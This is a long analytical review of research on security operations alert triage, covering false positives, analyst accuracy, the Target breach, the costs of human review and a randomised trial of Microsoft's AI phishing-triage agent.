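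At 03:59 the monitor raised its only alert about the attacker's own address. The router blocked the scans from that address, but the attacker had already controlled the server for 17 minutes and kept using it against others. Over the next three hours the defenders received 1,069 alerts about attempts to log in to outside websites, 15 about invalid security certificates, seven about password guessing, five about scans of whole sections of a network and three about scans of individual machines.

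These numbers are a poor guide to what the attacker was doing. The seven alerts about password guessing covered 5,164 connections, while each of the 1,069 website logins produced its own alert. The monitor combines some repeated events to keep the queue short, which loses details such as which machines somebody scanned. Yang and colleagues recovered those details from the connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years. When they counted each scanned machine separately, the 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. Any percentage of "alerts" therefore depends partly on how the software combines events.

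On the day of the break-in, the monitor raised 17,839 alerts, about 6% of them from this attack. Sorting the alerts by machine made the server stand out. The researchers also tested another way to find such machines, which scores each type of alert for rarity and adds up the scores of the different types a machine sets off in a day. The machines involved in all three attacks from this part of the period had unusually high totals. Three cases are too few to show how well the method works, and an analyst would also have to check the harmless machines with high totals.

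The later investigation had a more immediate benefit. All 1,069 website logins used the same username and password. The researchers searched the centre's other alerts for that pair and found it 3,377 times, in attempts by other attackers to get into the centre. The security team then had the router block login attempts that used known pairs of this kind.

### Attacks without an alert

Four of the 11 attacks between 2018 and 2022 set off no relevant network alert. In two of them, users noticed something was wrong, and in the other two the warning came from other people or tools, such as a mailing list for network administrators. All four attackers had taken over existing accounts. They stole a small amount of data, sent a few phishing emails or used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers log in to the centre from all over the world, so a login from an unfamiliar country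 is weak evidence of an attack. The monitor caught the other attackers mostly because their activity on the network was conspicuous after they got in.

Eleven attacks are a small sample. If they were a random sample of attacks on such a centre, a miss rate of four in 11 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 69%. The true rate may also be higher than four in 11, because the sample includes only attacks that somebody eventually found.

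The security team wrote new rules in response to what it had missed. After the cryptocurrency case, it added a rule for mining. When somebody later used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, the monitor raised one alert about it, out of 24,921 that day, and the team still found the miner. Analysts can find an attack in a large queue if they have reason to take a particular alert seriously.

### Detection in a day, investigation in weeks

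The study reports that over the past two decades the centre detected 66% of true attacks on the day they began. This figure is based on the 96 of 227 attacks for which the reports gave both a start date and a discovery date. Before 2011, some attacks went unnoticed for months. The centre then improved its logging, hired more staff and introduced a second login check, and has since found almost every attack in this group on the day it began. The study cannot show that these changes caused the improvement. The figures also leave out the slowest cases, because an attack that nobody discovered has no discovery date.

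Working hours still seem to affect when attacks are discovered. More attacks began outside the team's normal hours than during them, but most discoveries came during the working day, with a peak between eight and ten in the morning. Monday was the most common day for a discovery and Sunday the least common. The centre has somebody on duty around the clock, but fewer people at night and at weekends.

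Investigations took an average of 53 days and at most 253. The average comes from only 28 attacks since 2016, and it measures elapsed time, not the hours analysts worked. In the Postgres case, the team had to wait for colleagues elsewhere to recover a copy of the server. Among the attacks whose reports named the analysts, 65% needed at least two people, and a few needed six or seven.

### The dispute about false positives

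The interviews and survey by Alahmadi and colleagues cover several organisations but contain no alert records. In the survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, four were neutral and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. Only five agreed that their tools often missed attacks, but practitioners are in a poor position to judge this, since they may never learn about a missed attack. Eighteen wanted a human in the loop, though this question also concerned their own jobs.

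The "99%" in the study's title is an estimate by a lead analyst at a British company that monitors other organisations' networks, and the researchers did not check the company's alerts. One survey participant reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 in 200. The share at the Illinois centre, at most 73%, is also well below 99%, although the analyst may have counted failed attacks as false positives too.

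*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) had reported almost the opposite three years earlier. Of the eight analysts and ten managers interviewed, 15 said that false positives were not a major issue for their SOC. According to the paper's introduction, none of the 18 saw a major issue, which contradicts the paper's results. Participants usually dealt with false positives by tuning, in which analysts adjust a rule after it has flagged something harmless. One manager said he could remove every false positive this way but would then miss some real attacks.

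Benign triggers explain much of the disagreement. Kokulu and colleagues defined a false positive as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious. When asked about false positives, one analyst may leave out a correct alert about an outdated version of Java because the tool made no mistake, while another may include it because it did not reveal an attack. They could therefore disagree about how common false positives are in the same queue. The Illinois data support this explanation, since benign triggers there were more common than false alarms could have been.

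The most common complaint in the 2019 interviews, from 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, was that they could not see everything on their own network. Some had no full list of devices, and others received alerts from machines they had never agreed to monitor. An analyst needs this information to recognise a benign trigger. The participants may therefore have had much the same problem as the Oxford interviewees but described it as poor visibility.

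The two studies also asked different questions. A survey participant can agree that false positives are frequent without considering them a major problem, especially if most take a few seconds to close. More than half of the participants in 2019 were managers, who may not read the alerts themselves. Participants worried more about broken tools, which two thirds of the managers and three in eight analysts reported. One SOC had waited a week for a vendor to repair its SIEM. Both studies used small samples recruited partly through personal contacts, so neither can show how common an opinion is across the industry.

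### How far the results apply elsewhere

The Illinois centre is unusual because much of its network is open to researchers elsewhere. A company that admits only its own employees through a strict firewall would probably see fewer scans and fewer benign triggers from joint projects. The study covers only network alerts. The researchers had no access to the centre's other alerts, which came from software on its computers, partner organisations and commercial products. The monitor mainly used rules that people had written, so the percentages are little guide to the accuracy of a tool based on machine learning.

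Comparable data from other organisations are scarce. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tests its method on several datasets, but only one comes from a company's working network, and the others come from simulations.

*ADR* (2026) describes a system that watches employees' sessions with AI agents and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers. The reviewers judged 34% of these sessions to be true positives, 17% to be correctly flagged but not malicious, and 49% to be false positives. The middle group came mainly from the company's own security testers and corresponds to benign triggers. False alarms were almost three times as common as benign triggers, the reverse of the pattern in Illinois. However, the two sets of percentages come from different stages of checking as well as different tools, because this system had already filtered the sessions before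 people saw them. Many of the false positives were long, complicated sessions that it had referred as a precaution. The most common true positives involved exposed passwords or keys, which need attention but are not necessarily the work of an attacker.

*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a study done with the SOC of a much larger organisation, an internet company that serves billions of people. The paper gives inconsistent alert volumes, with tens of thousands a day in one place and thousands in another, and either thousands or hundreds left for people after filtering. An analyst needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert. At ten minutes each, the 13,800 daily alerts that remained in Illinois would have occupied nearly 290 full-time analysts, so the team of nine could not have investigated most of them.

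Microsoft has published alerts from far more organisations in a collection called GUIDE. According to *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026), GUIDE contains 1.6 million alerts and a million incidents from 6,100 organisations. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) explains that customers graded each incident, a group of related alerts, as a true positive, a benign positive or a false positive. Benign triggers therefore have a formal category, which also makes the data more useful for training. However, failed attacks have no separate grade, and the grades are customers' judgements, made without the kind of forensic reports that Yang and colleagues could use to confirm true attacks.

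Surveys that security vendors publish or cite are easier to find but provide weaker evidence. In Splunk's *State of Security 2025* (2025), 59% of respondents said they had too many alerts and 55% said they had too many false positives. Rapid7, another vendor, cites a 2025 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 73% of organisations named false positives as their main difficulty in detection. Both vendors sell products meant to reduce these problems. The percentages are also shares of respondents, not of alerts, and respondents may use "false positive" to mean a false alarm, a benign trigger or a failed attack.

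## How accurately analysts tell real alerts from false ones

Yang and colleagues used incident reports and help from administrators to work out afterwards what had caused the Illinois alerts. An analyst on shift has minutes for each alert and, like the tool, makes mistakes. The precision formula therefore also applies to analysts, whose recall and false-positive rate depend on which alerts they escalate (pass on for further investigation). Few studies have measured these rates with working analysts.

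### Six cases from one European SOC

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. The test used six cases that the SOC had handled some weeks earlier, with 24 alerts and nearly 35,000 logged events in total. The correct answers came from the SOC's incident records and its asset database, a list of machines and their roles.

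The analysts had 30 minutes for all six cases. They used their normal tools but could not consult colleagues or AI. For each case they decided whether the alert was true or false and explained the decision in their own words.

| Case | Events | Paper's label | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Scheduled scan by the company's own vulnerability scanner | 2,034 | False positive | 12 | 8 |
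| 2. Outbound connections that a firewall rule allowed for developers | 1,340 | False positive | 11 | 1 |
| 3. A machine trying to contact an attacker's control server | 2 | True positive | 9 | 5 |
| 4. Windows checking its internet connection, on a machine that distributes network traffic | 31,518 | False positive | 9 | 2 |
| 5. Repeated messages from a device on unstable Wi-Fi | 2 | False positive | 9 | 3 |
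| 6. A malicious script that security software had quarantined | 2 | True positive | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made 60 correct decisions out of 72 (83%), compared with the 67% that someone would have scored by dismissing all six cases unread. On the two real threats, they were right 19 times out of 24 (79%), were wrong four times, and gave no answer once. Other software had already stopped the immediate danger in both cases, but the machine in case 3 still needed attention because something on it had tried to reach the attacker.

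Cases 3, 4 and 5 produced the fewest correct decisions. Moosmann and colleagues think the difficulty depended on where the clues were. In case 1, the asset database identified the scanner, which was enough to decide the case. In case 5, analysts had to combine several fields of the log, and in case 4 they had to find the relevant detail among more than 31,000 events. The evidence for this ranking is weak. Three analysts got case 1 right and case 3 wrong, and nobody did the reverse. If the two cases were equally hard, three analysts who each got only one of them right would all get the same one right a quarter of the time. The paper gives a probability of about 8%, apparently from an approximation that does not suit such small numbers.

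The right answer to case 4 is also uncertain. The paper labels it a false positive, but says in a footnote that this machine should never have made such checks and that the alert is a true alarm. Both labels could be correct if the machine was misconfigured, because there would be a problem to fix but no attacker. If "true alarm" was the right answer, the nine analysts marked correct were wrong, the other three were right, and the overall score would be 75%.

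### Correct decisions with poor explanations

Only 22 of the 57 explanations for correct decisions (39%) were valid, though the paper's results for individual cases add up to 23. The researchers rejected explanations that repeated the alert's name, copied the SIEM's output, or would fit any alert, such as "this is suspicious". They praised one explanation in case 6 that noted a hacking tool's name and a strange user account, and concluded that the script came from a penetration test, an attack that a company orders on itself. If that was right, even this "true positive" was a benign trigger.

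The gap between correct verdicts and valid explanations was largest in case 2, where 11 analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic but only one could say why it was harmless. Some confirmed that they had dismissed it because it seemed normal. That works as long as harmless traffic looks normal and attacks do not, but an intruder on a developer's machine could produce similar connections. An analyst who knows that a firewall rule permits the traffic can check whether the rule covers a given connection. A valid explanation also helps the next person who handles the alert, and a customer may ask for one.

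The 39% figure doesn't prove that the analysts lacked understanding in the remaining cases. They had about five minutes per case, and most said this was too little. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the reason but expressed it badly, since they had little practice writing such explanations. The scoring also required judgement. Three people rated the answers and initially agreed on 82% of them, and one of the two who had helped choose the cases made the final decisions.

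Neither experience nor confidence reliably indicated a good explanation. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several usable explanations. A third, who was very confident, finished in 18 minutes without looking at details such as addresses and domains. These are individual examples, and a group of 12 is too small to rule out a moderate link between experience and performance. Still, the examples suggest that a SOC should check analysts' work even when they are confident in it.

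The researchers say the best performers had different backgrounds but similar methods. These analysts read several log fields, compared the SIEM with the asset database, and looked for related events. The choice of top performers is debatable, because two of the three gave only two valid explanations each, while an analyst who was not among them gave three. But the analysts' comments also suggest that method mattered. Many complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database.

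### What a fixed procedure changes

In *‘Give Me Structure’*, an earlier study at a commercial SOC in Eindhoven, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) tested whether a better method reduces missed attacks. They recruited ten newly hired junior analysts. Real attacks were too rare for the experiment, so they fed recorded attack traffic into a copy of the SOC's systems and mixed the resulting alerts with ordinary ones from a customer's network.

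Five analysts worked as usual. The other five followed a four-stage procedure: they checked whether the alert was relevant to the customer, looked for related alerts, examined the machine's behaviour, and then looked for evidence that an attack had succeeded. A senior analyst had labelled 50 of the 200 alerts, so the researchers could score the decisions on those.

| | Alerts worth escalating: correct | Harmless alerts: correct | All: correct |
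|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual method | 29 of 44 (66%) | 53 of 56 (95%) | 82% |
| Four-stage procedure | 39 of 44 (89%) | 53 of 56 (95%) | 92% |

Without the procedure, the analysts were right 82% of the time, almost the same as in the 2026 study, but they dismissed a third of the alerts they should have escalated. Such misses barely lower overall accuracy when most alerts are harmless. Individual results also varied widely. One analyst without the procedure recognised three of eight important alerts, and another recognised eight of nine.

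The procedure probably helped, but its effect may be smaller than the experiment suggests. The researchers gave it to the first five recruits and used the next five for comparison, instead of assigning people at random. The senior analyst who supplied the right answers had also helped design the procedure, which may partly explain why analysts trained in it agreed with those answers.

A later study, *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025), recorded what five junior analysts at a commercial SOC looked at when nobody prescribed a method. The analysts thought aloud during 400 investigations. They considered related or earlier alerts in only 48% of them, and searched only once for how often the same alert had occurred before. Real attacks took a median of eight steps to investigate, twice as many as harmless alerts.

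The researchers then built the four stages into the SIEM as a checklist that retrieved some of the information automatically. Four new analysts who used it considered other alerts in 89% of their investigations and needed a median of 5.5 steps for real attacks. The comparison covers the information they gathered and how many steps they took, so it does not show whether they made fewer mistakes.

### False alarms and alert fatigue

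Junior analysts may see few real attacks among thousands of harmless alerts, and this can affect their work. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, attribute alert fatigue to many alerts combined with frequent false alarms and time pressure. Axelsson predicted that people would stop caring about an alarm that is usually false. That prediction concerned only false alarms, and a laboratory experiment has since tested their effect.

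*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an experiment with 51 volunteers, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists at an American university. They played junior analysts and judged alerts about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. A written guide explained how to recognise harmless causes, such as a virtual private network that makes a user appear to be elsewhere. Each volunteer judged 50 alerts, plus two that tested whether they were paying attention. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other. The volunteers did not know the false alarm rate or learn whether their answers were right.

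| Median result | 50% false (25 people) | 86% false (26 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of real threats escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alerts that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The experiment found no significant difference between the groups in how many real threats people recognised. This is weak evidence that the groups recognised them equally well, because the second group saw only seven real threats. Its average recall was also lower (69% against 78%), although its median was slightly higher.

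Most of the fall in precision comes from the larger share of harmless alerts in the second group, though the paper treats it as evidence that more false alarms make analysts less accurate. The medians for the first group imply that people escalated about 21% of harmless alerts. If the second group had performed as well, it would have escalated about six of its seven real threats and nine of its 43 harmless alerts. Its precision would then have been about 39%, not far above the 33% it achieved. The average share of correct decisions was also almost identical in the two groups, at 75% and 76%. The experiment therefore shows that more false alarms cause more unnecessary escalations, but it doesn't show that people judged individual alerts worse.

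The extra time is a clearer drawback, though the mix of alerts may also explain some of it. If harmless alerts take longer to judge than real ones, a group that gets more harmless alerts will be slower even if its analysts are not tired or distrustful. The paper does not compare the times for the two kinds of alert.

One participant in the second group admitted to escalating many doubtful alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". This can be sensible. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *M* the cost of missing an attack and *W* the cost of an unnecessary investigation. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Escalation is cheaper when

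*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

In an example from Chowdhury and Tanvir, a missed attack costs ten times as much as an unnecessary investigation, so an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 9% chance of being real. They simulated analysts' decisions with fixed rules, so their results don't show how people respond to such a threshold.

These results don't settle whether fatigue causes analysts to miss attacks. The experiment took less than an hour, while a SOC analyst may see mostly harmless alerts for months. The paper cites work by Sawyer and Hancock on phishing, in which people did become worse at recognising threats when 99% of the emails were harmless. That rate is closer to some analysts' queues than the 86% in the experiment.

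### The escalation that failed at Target

The 2013 break-in at Target shows a different problem, since the first team to see the alert handled it correctly. According to the US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, the attackers installed software on 30 November to move stolen card data out of Target's network. FireEye, Target's new detection product, raised an urgent alert then and again each time the attackers installed an updated version, around midnight on the night of 2 December. Target's antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

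Target's security team in Bangalore passed the 30 November alerts to headquarters in Minneapolis. Stolen data began leaving the network on 2 December, so the headquarters team had about two days to prevent the loss. Target's executives testified that they learned of the theft only when the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December. The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

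Accounts differ on how Target's security team in Minneapolis responded. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014), summarising a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that the team did not react. Target told reporters that its staff had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow-up", according to Associated Press' *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014). This was a false negative by a human reviewer if Target's account is right, but there may have been no real review if Bloomberg's is.

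Associated Press' *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert* (2014) also quotes a spokeswoman on the "vast number of technical events" that Target logs each week. Alert fatigue is therefore a plausible explanation, but nobody has published the team's queue or its reasoning. The evidence is somewhat stronger for another American retailer, Neiman Marcus. According to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, its staff ignored almost 60,000 alarms during a break-in because they considered them false positives.

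Target had switched off FireEye's automatic deletion of malware. Two experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and interrupted email and web traffic. Switching it off was a reasonable way to avoid those interruptions, but it meant that a correct alert had no effect unless someone acted on it. Automatic deletion might have stopped the theft at Target, although the attackers could have tried again with different software.

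### The cost of reviewing every alert

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of Target's choice between automatic deletion and human review. The model contains no data from real analysts. In the model, people review a random share of the alerts and software acts on the rest.

Let *D* be the share of attacks that the tools detect, *c* the share of alerts that people review, and *h* the share of real threats that the reviewers recognise. (The paper writes *c* as *p*_review and *h* as *d*_H.) Of the detected attacks, a share 1 − *c* goes straight to automatic action. People review the remaining share *c* and recognise *c* × *h*. The share of all attacks that leads to action is therefore

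*D* × (1 − *c* + *c* × *h*).

By the same reasoning, if the tools flag a share *F* of harmless events and reviewers mistake a share *m* of the flagged ones for threats, the share of harmless events that leads to action is *F* × (1 − *c* + *c* × *m*).

Aljumaily and colleagues assume *D* = 0.984, *F* = 0.143, *h* = 0.90 and *m* = 0.05. With full review, *c* is 1 and detection is 0.984 × 0.90 = 0.886. The paper gives 0.885 because it uses a less rounded value of *D*. It also assumes that 2% of events are malicious, so 10,000 events would include 200 attacks.

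| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection | Attacks missed (of 200) | False alarms reaching action | Harmless events acted on (of 9,800) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12% | 0.971 | 6 | 0.126 | 1,235 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 8 | 0.109 | 1,068 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 23 | 0.007 | 69 |

Moving from 12% to full review misses 17 more attacks but avoids nearly 1,170 mistaken actions, or about 68 for each extra missed attack. Ignoring the reviewers' wages, full review is better if a missed attack does less harm than 68 mistaken actions. The case for review is stronger when attacks are rarer. With one attack in 10,000 events and the same error rates, review would avoid about 14,000 mistaken actions for each extra missed attack.

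Aljumaily and colleagues' formulas do not support their conclusion that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Both results change in a straight line as *c* rises, so each additional reviewed alert brings the same expected benefit and harm. Depending on the costs, the best choice is to review either nothing or as much as the staff can manage. An intermediate amount could be best if analysts became less accurate as their workload grew, or if they began with the alerts where review helps most, but the model includes neither possibility.

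The finding that review reduces detection depends on the model's assumption that automatic action stops every detected attack whose alert goes unreviewed. In many SOCs, an unread alert leads to no action. Detection is then *D* × *c* × *h*, which rises from about 0.11 at 12% review to 0.886 at full review, the opposite of the paper's result. More generally, if automatic action stops a share *a* of detected attacks, review improves detection when *h* is greater than *a*. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable automatic action would favour more review.

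The assumed 90% recall is also optimistic for some teams. The junior analysts in Eindhoven recognised 66% of important alerts with their usual method. At that rate, full review in the model would reduce detection to 0.65. Their colleagues recognised 89% using the four-stage procedure, which would give a detection rate of 0.87. The assumption that reviewers wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts matches both groups.

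### When a second reviewer helps

Adding another reviewer can raise or lower detection, depending on which alerts that person sees. At Target, the second team reviewed the alerts that the first had escalated and could dismiss them. If two reviewers each recognise 90% of real threats, make independent mistakes and must both agree, together they recognise 81%. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms further, but the second reviewer cannot recover an attack that the first dismissed.

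To catch attacks the first reviewer missed, the second reviewer has to look at dismissed alerts, and either reviewer must be able to escalate. If the first reviewer catches a share *h* of the threats in the queue, and the second misses a share *s* of those the first missed, together they miss (1 − *h*) × *s* of the threats. If each reviewer catches 90% of threats, together they miss 1% when their mistakes are independent and 10% when the second always makes the same mistakes as the first. A second review also adds false escalations. If each reviewer wrongly escalates 5% of harmless alerts, independent mistakes raise the combined rate to almost 10%.

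Two analysts from the same team are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, because they share training, tools and ideas about what is normal. Case 4 in the 2026 study may be an example. If the footnote is right and the alert was a true alarm, nine of the 12 analysts wrongly dismissed it. If one of those nine had been checked by a second analyst, chosen at random from the other 11, the second would have had an eight in 11 (73%) chance of making the same mistake.

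Even when two analysts agree on the right answer, their agreement may be weak evidence that it is right. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic in case 2, but most could not give a valid reason, so a second analyst's agreement that it looked normal would have been a weak check on the first. A second reviewer is more likely to find a mistake by starting from different evidence, such as the asset database or the machine's earlier alerts, and deciding before seeing the first verdict, whether it came from a colleague or an AI tool.

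## A randomised trial of an AI agent that sorts reported phishing emails

Most suspicious emails that employees report turn out to be harmless, but somebody has to check them. Microsoft sells an AI agent for this work, built on a language model. It reads each reported email, examines the links and attachments, and writes a verdict with an explanation. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent closes alerts for emails it judges harmless and leaves alerts for those it judges malicious open for an analyst. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) calls this rule "resolve-benign" and tests how the agent affects analysts' work.

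Under this rule, an analyst can correct a wrong "malicious" verdict, but nobody sees a wrong "harmless" verdict unless somebody reopens the alert.

### Three groups of analysts and some planted errors

Bono, who works at Microsoft, recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and assigned them to three groups at random.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdict and explanation |
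|---|---:|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the agent judged malicious came first | Shown |
| Blind | 59 | Same as the Aware group | Hidden |

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers found that 11 were malicious and 82 harmless. For each email, the analysts received screenshots, the text, a list of links and a record of what happened when software opened the links safely. They then marked the email as malicious or not and could not go back.

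The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono introduced mistakes for the analysts to react to. To create a wrong "harmless" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless email. For example, a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a real message from Microsoft 365. The trial used ten malicious emails with wrong "harmless" verdicts and five harmless emails with wrong "malicious" verdicts.

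Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent's verdicts were correct for 23 of them, four malicious and 19 harmless. The other two verdicts were planted errors, with one harmless email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled harmless. The agent appeared to have a precision and recall of 80%, since four of its five "malicious" verdicts were right and it caught four of the five malicious emails. Bono writes that this is close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples. An agent with that accuracy would have had only about a 1% chance of a perfect score on the original 93 emails, so the sample may have been unusually easy, or the agent may have improved since those measurements.

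The Aware group learned in advance that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "harmless" ones were correct. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Those who made an honest effort received $35 to $85, depending on how they ranked on accuracy and speed combined.

All three groups in the trial went through all 25 emails, so nobody worked under the resolve-benign rule. Bono calculated the rule's effect afterwards by combining the analysts' decisions on the emails the agent had flagged with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

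### Why analysts found more threats per minute

The trial's main measure is the number of true positives per analyst minute, where a true positive is a malicious email that the analyst recognises. If a share *p* of the emails is malicious, analysts recognise a share *r* of those, and an email takes *t* minutes on average, then

true positives per minute = (*p* × *r*) / *t*.

Under resolve-benign, analysts open only the emails that the agent flagged, so the agent's precision replaces *p*. In the original sample, this raises the malicious share of the emails they open from 12% to 100%, a more than eightfold increase. Analysts also spent longer on each flagged email, which reduced the overall gain to 6.5 times. The published average times imply that, in mail like the original sample, analysts would have found about one malicious email every four minutes with the agent, compared with about one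 every 24 minutes in the control group.

| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | True positives per minute, compared with control | Share of the gain from skipping "harmless" emails |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The gain shrinks as the share of malicious emails rises, because there is less harmless mail to skip. To find out where the gain came from, Bono also applied the rule to the Blind group, which had not seen any verdicts. Leaving the "harmless" emails unread explained about 83% of the gain on the original sample, and the verdicts and explanations explained the other 17%.

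Microsoft's advertising changed the meaning of this rate. In *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, which announced the agent's general release, Pinkston (2025) wrote that the agent had "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". The agent could not have done this on the same set of emails, because the control group had already found 79% of the malicious ones.

### Better precision, uncertain recall

Bono also compared the groups by F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

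F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only if both are high. The figures below are group averages, with resolve-benign applied to the Aware group.

| | Control | Aware, agent 100% accurate | Aware, agent 80% accurate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Bono reports that, after adjusting for the analysts' experience, F1 rose by 77% with the perfect agent and 48% with the less accurate one. Most of the improvement came from precision. Under resolve-benign, an analyst can only raise a false positive on an email the agent has also wrongly flagged, so a perfect agent guarantees 100% precision. The comparison probably understates this advantage, because the control group's 42% precision was measured on queues in which a fifth of the emails were malicious. At the original rate of 12%, the group's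 precision would have been about 23%.

Recall matters more for protection. With the less accurate agent, recall fell by nine points, or by four after the adjustment for experience, and Bono reports that the change was not statistically significant. This does not show that recall stayed the same, because, judging by the published p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about seven. The example of an acceptable result in one of the trial's research questions was a difference of at most three points, and the trial was too small to establish that the difference was within that limit.

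The adjustment is also hard to follow. Analysts with less than a year's experience had a recall eight or nine points higher than the others, and they made up 20% of the Aware group and 31% of the control group. That imbalance would lower the Aware group's average recall by only about one point, but the adjustment removed about five points. Differences among the more experienced analysts may explain the rest.

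### How analysts responded to the agent's mistakes

The most important result for human review is that 46% of the Aware group missed a malicious email when it carried a planted "harmless" verdict. In the control group, which saw the same kind of email without a verdict, 17% missed it.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious, correct verdict | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
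| Harmless, correct verdict | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrong verdict | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Malicious, wrong verdict | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Each analyst saw one malicious email with a wrong verdict, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 people in the Aware group and 9 of 52 in the control group. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 46 points. Even a 12-point difference would matter to a SOC that relies on people to catch the agent's mistakes.

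Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect on mistakes, and the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts, but the evidence is weaker than these results suggest. The interval for the effect on mistakes runs from about 13 points fewer to 24 points more, so a substantial effect is still possible. The Aware group also saw the flagged emails first, when people may have been working slowly because the task was new. A comparison with the Blind group, which saw the emails in the same order, could have shown how much the order mattered, but Bono does not report that group's times or its results on the planted errors.

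Research on automation bias separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). In the phishing trial, the clear increase was in missed threats. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in only 9% of trials and military cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, so its low figures are weak evidence of whether an analyst would notice an attack that an agent had called harmless.

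### Why the "harmless" verdict was persuasive

The verdicts also helped analysts avoid false alarms. When shown a correct "harmless" verdict, they wrongly called 14% of harmless emails malicious, compared with 35% in the control group. The verdict may have made analysts less willing to call any email malicious, which could explain both this improvement and the extra missed attacks.

Psychologists separate this willingness from the ability to tell two things apart. They measure the ability with d′ ("d-prime"):

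d′ = *z*(share of malicious emails flagged) − *z*(share of harmless emails flagged).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the control group, d′ is *z*(0.83) − *z*(0.35), or about 1.34. For the Aware group's decisions on emails with a "harmless" verdict, it is *z*(0.54) − *z*(0.14), or about 1.18. The two values are close, given how few planted errors each analyst saw. The calculation doesn't account for differences between analysts, but it suggests that the verdict mostly made them demand stronger evidence before calling an email malicious.

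The trial's scoring gave analysts a reason to accept "harmless" verdicts without checking them. A correct answer earned four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so answering "malicious" earned more on average whenever the chance that an email was malicious was above 20%. Because 20% of the emails in the queue were malicious, a control analyst started at that threshold. An Aware analyst who trusted the stated accuracy started at 5% after reading a "harmless" verdict, and needed evidence almost five times as likely to appear in a malicious email as in a harmless one to reach the threshold. Someone who accepted all 20 "harmless" verdicts without opening the emails would have lost only four of the 40 possible points and finished sooner.

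Some of the 46% may therefore reflect a sensible response to the rules. The term automation bias fits only if analysts accepted the verdict without enough checking, and the trial does not settle this. The Aware group spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email and the control group about 2.4, but this difference could be due to chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.)

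People may also leave an AI system's mistakes uncorrected because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An analyst can accept a "harmless" verdict with one click, but has to open the files and look for evidence if they doubt it.

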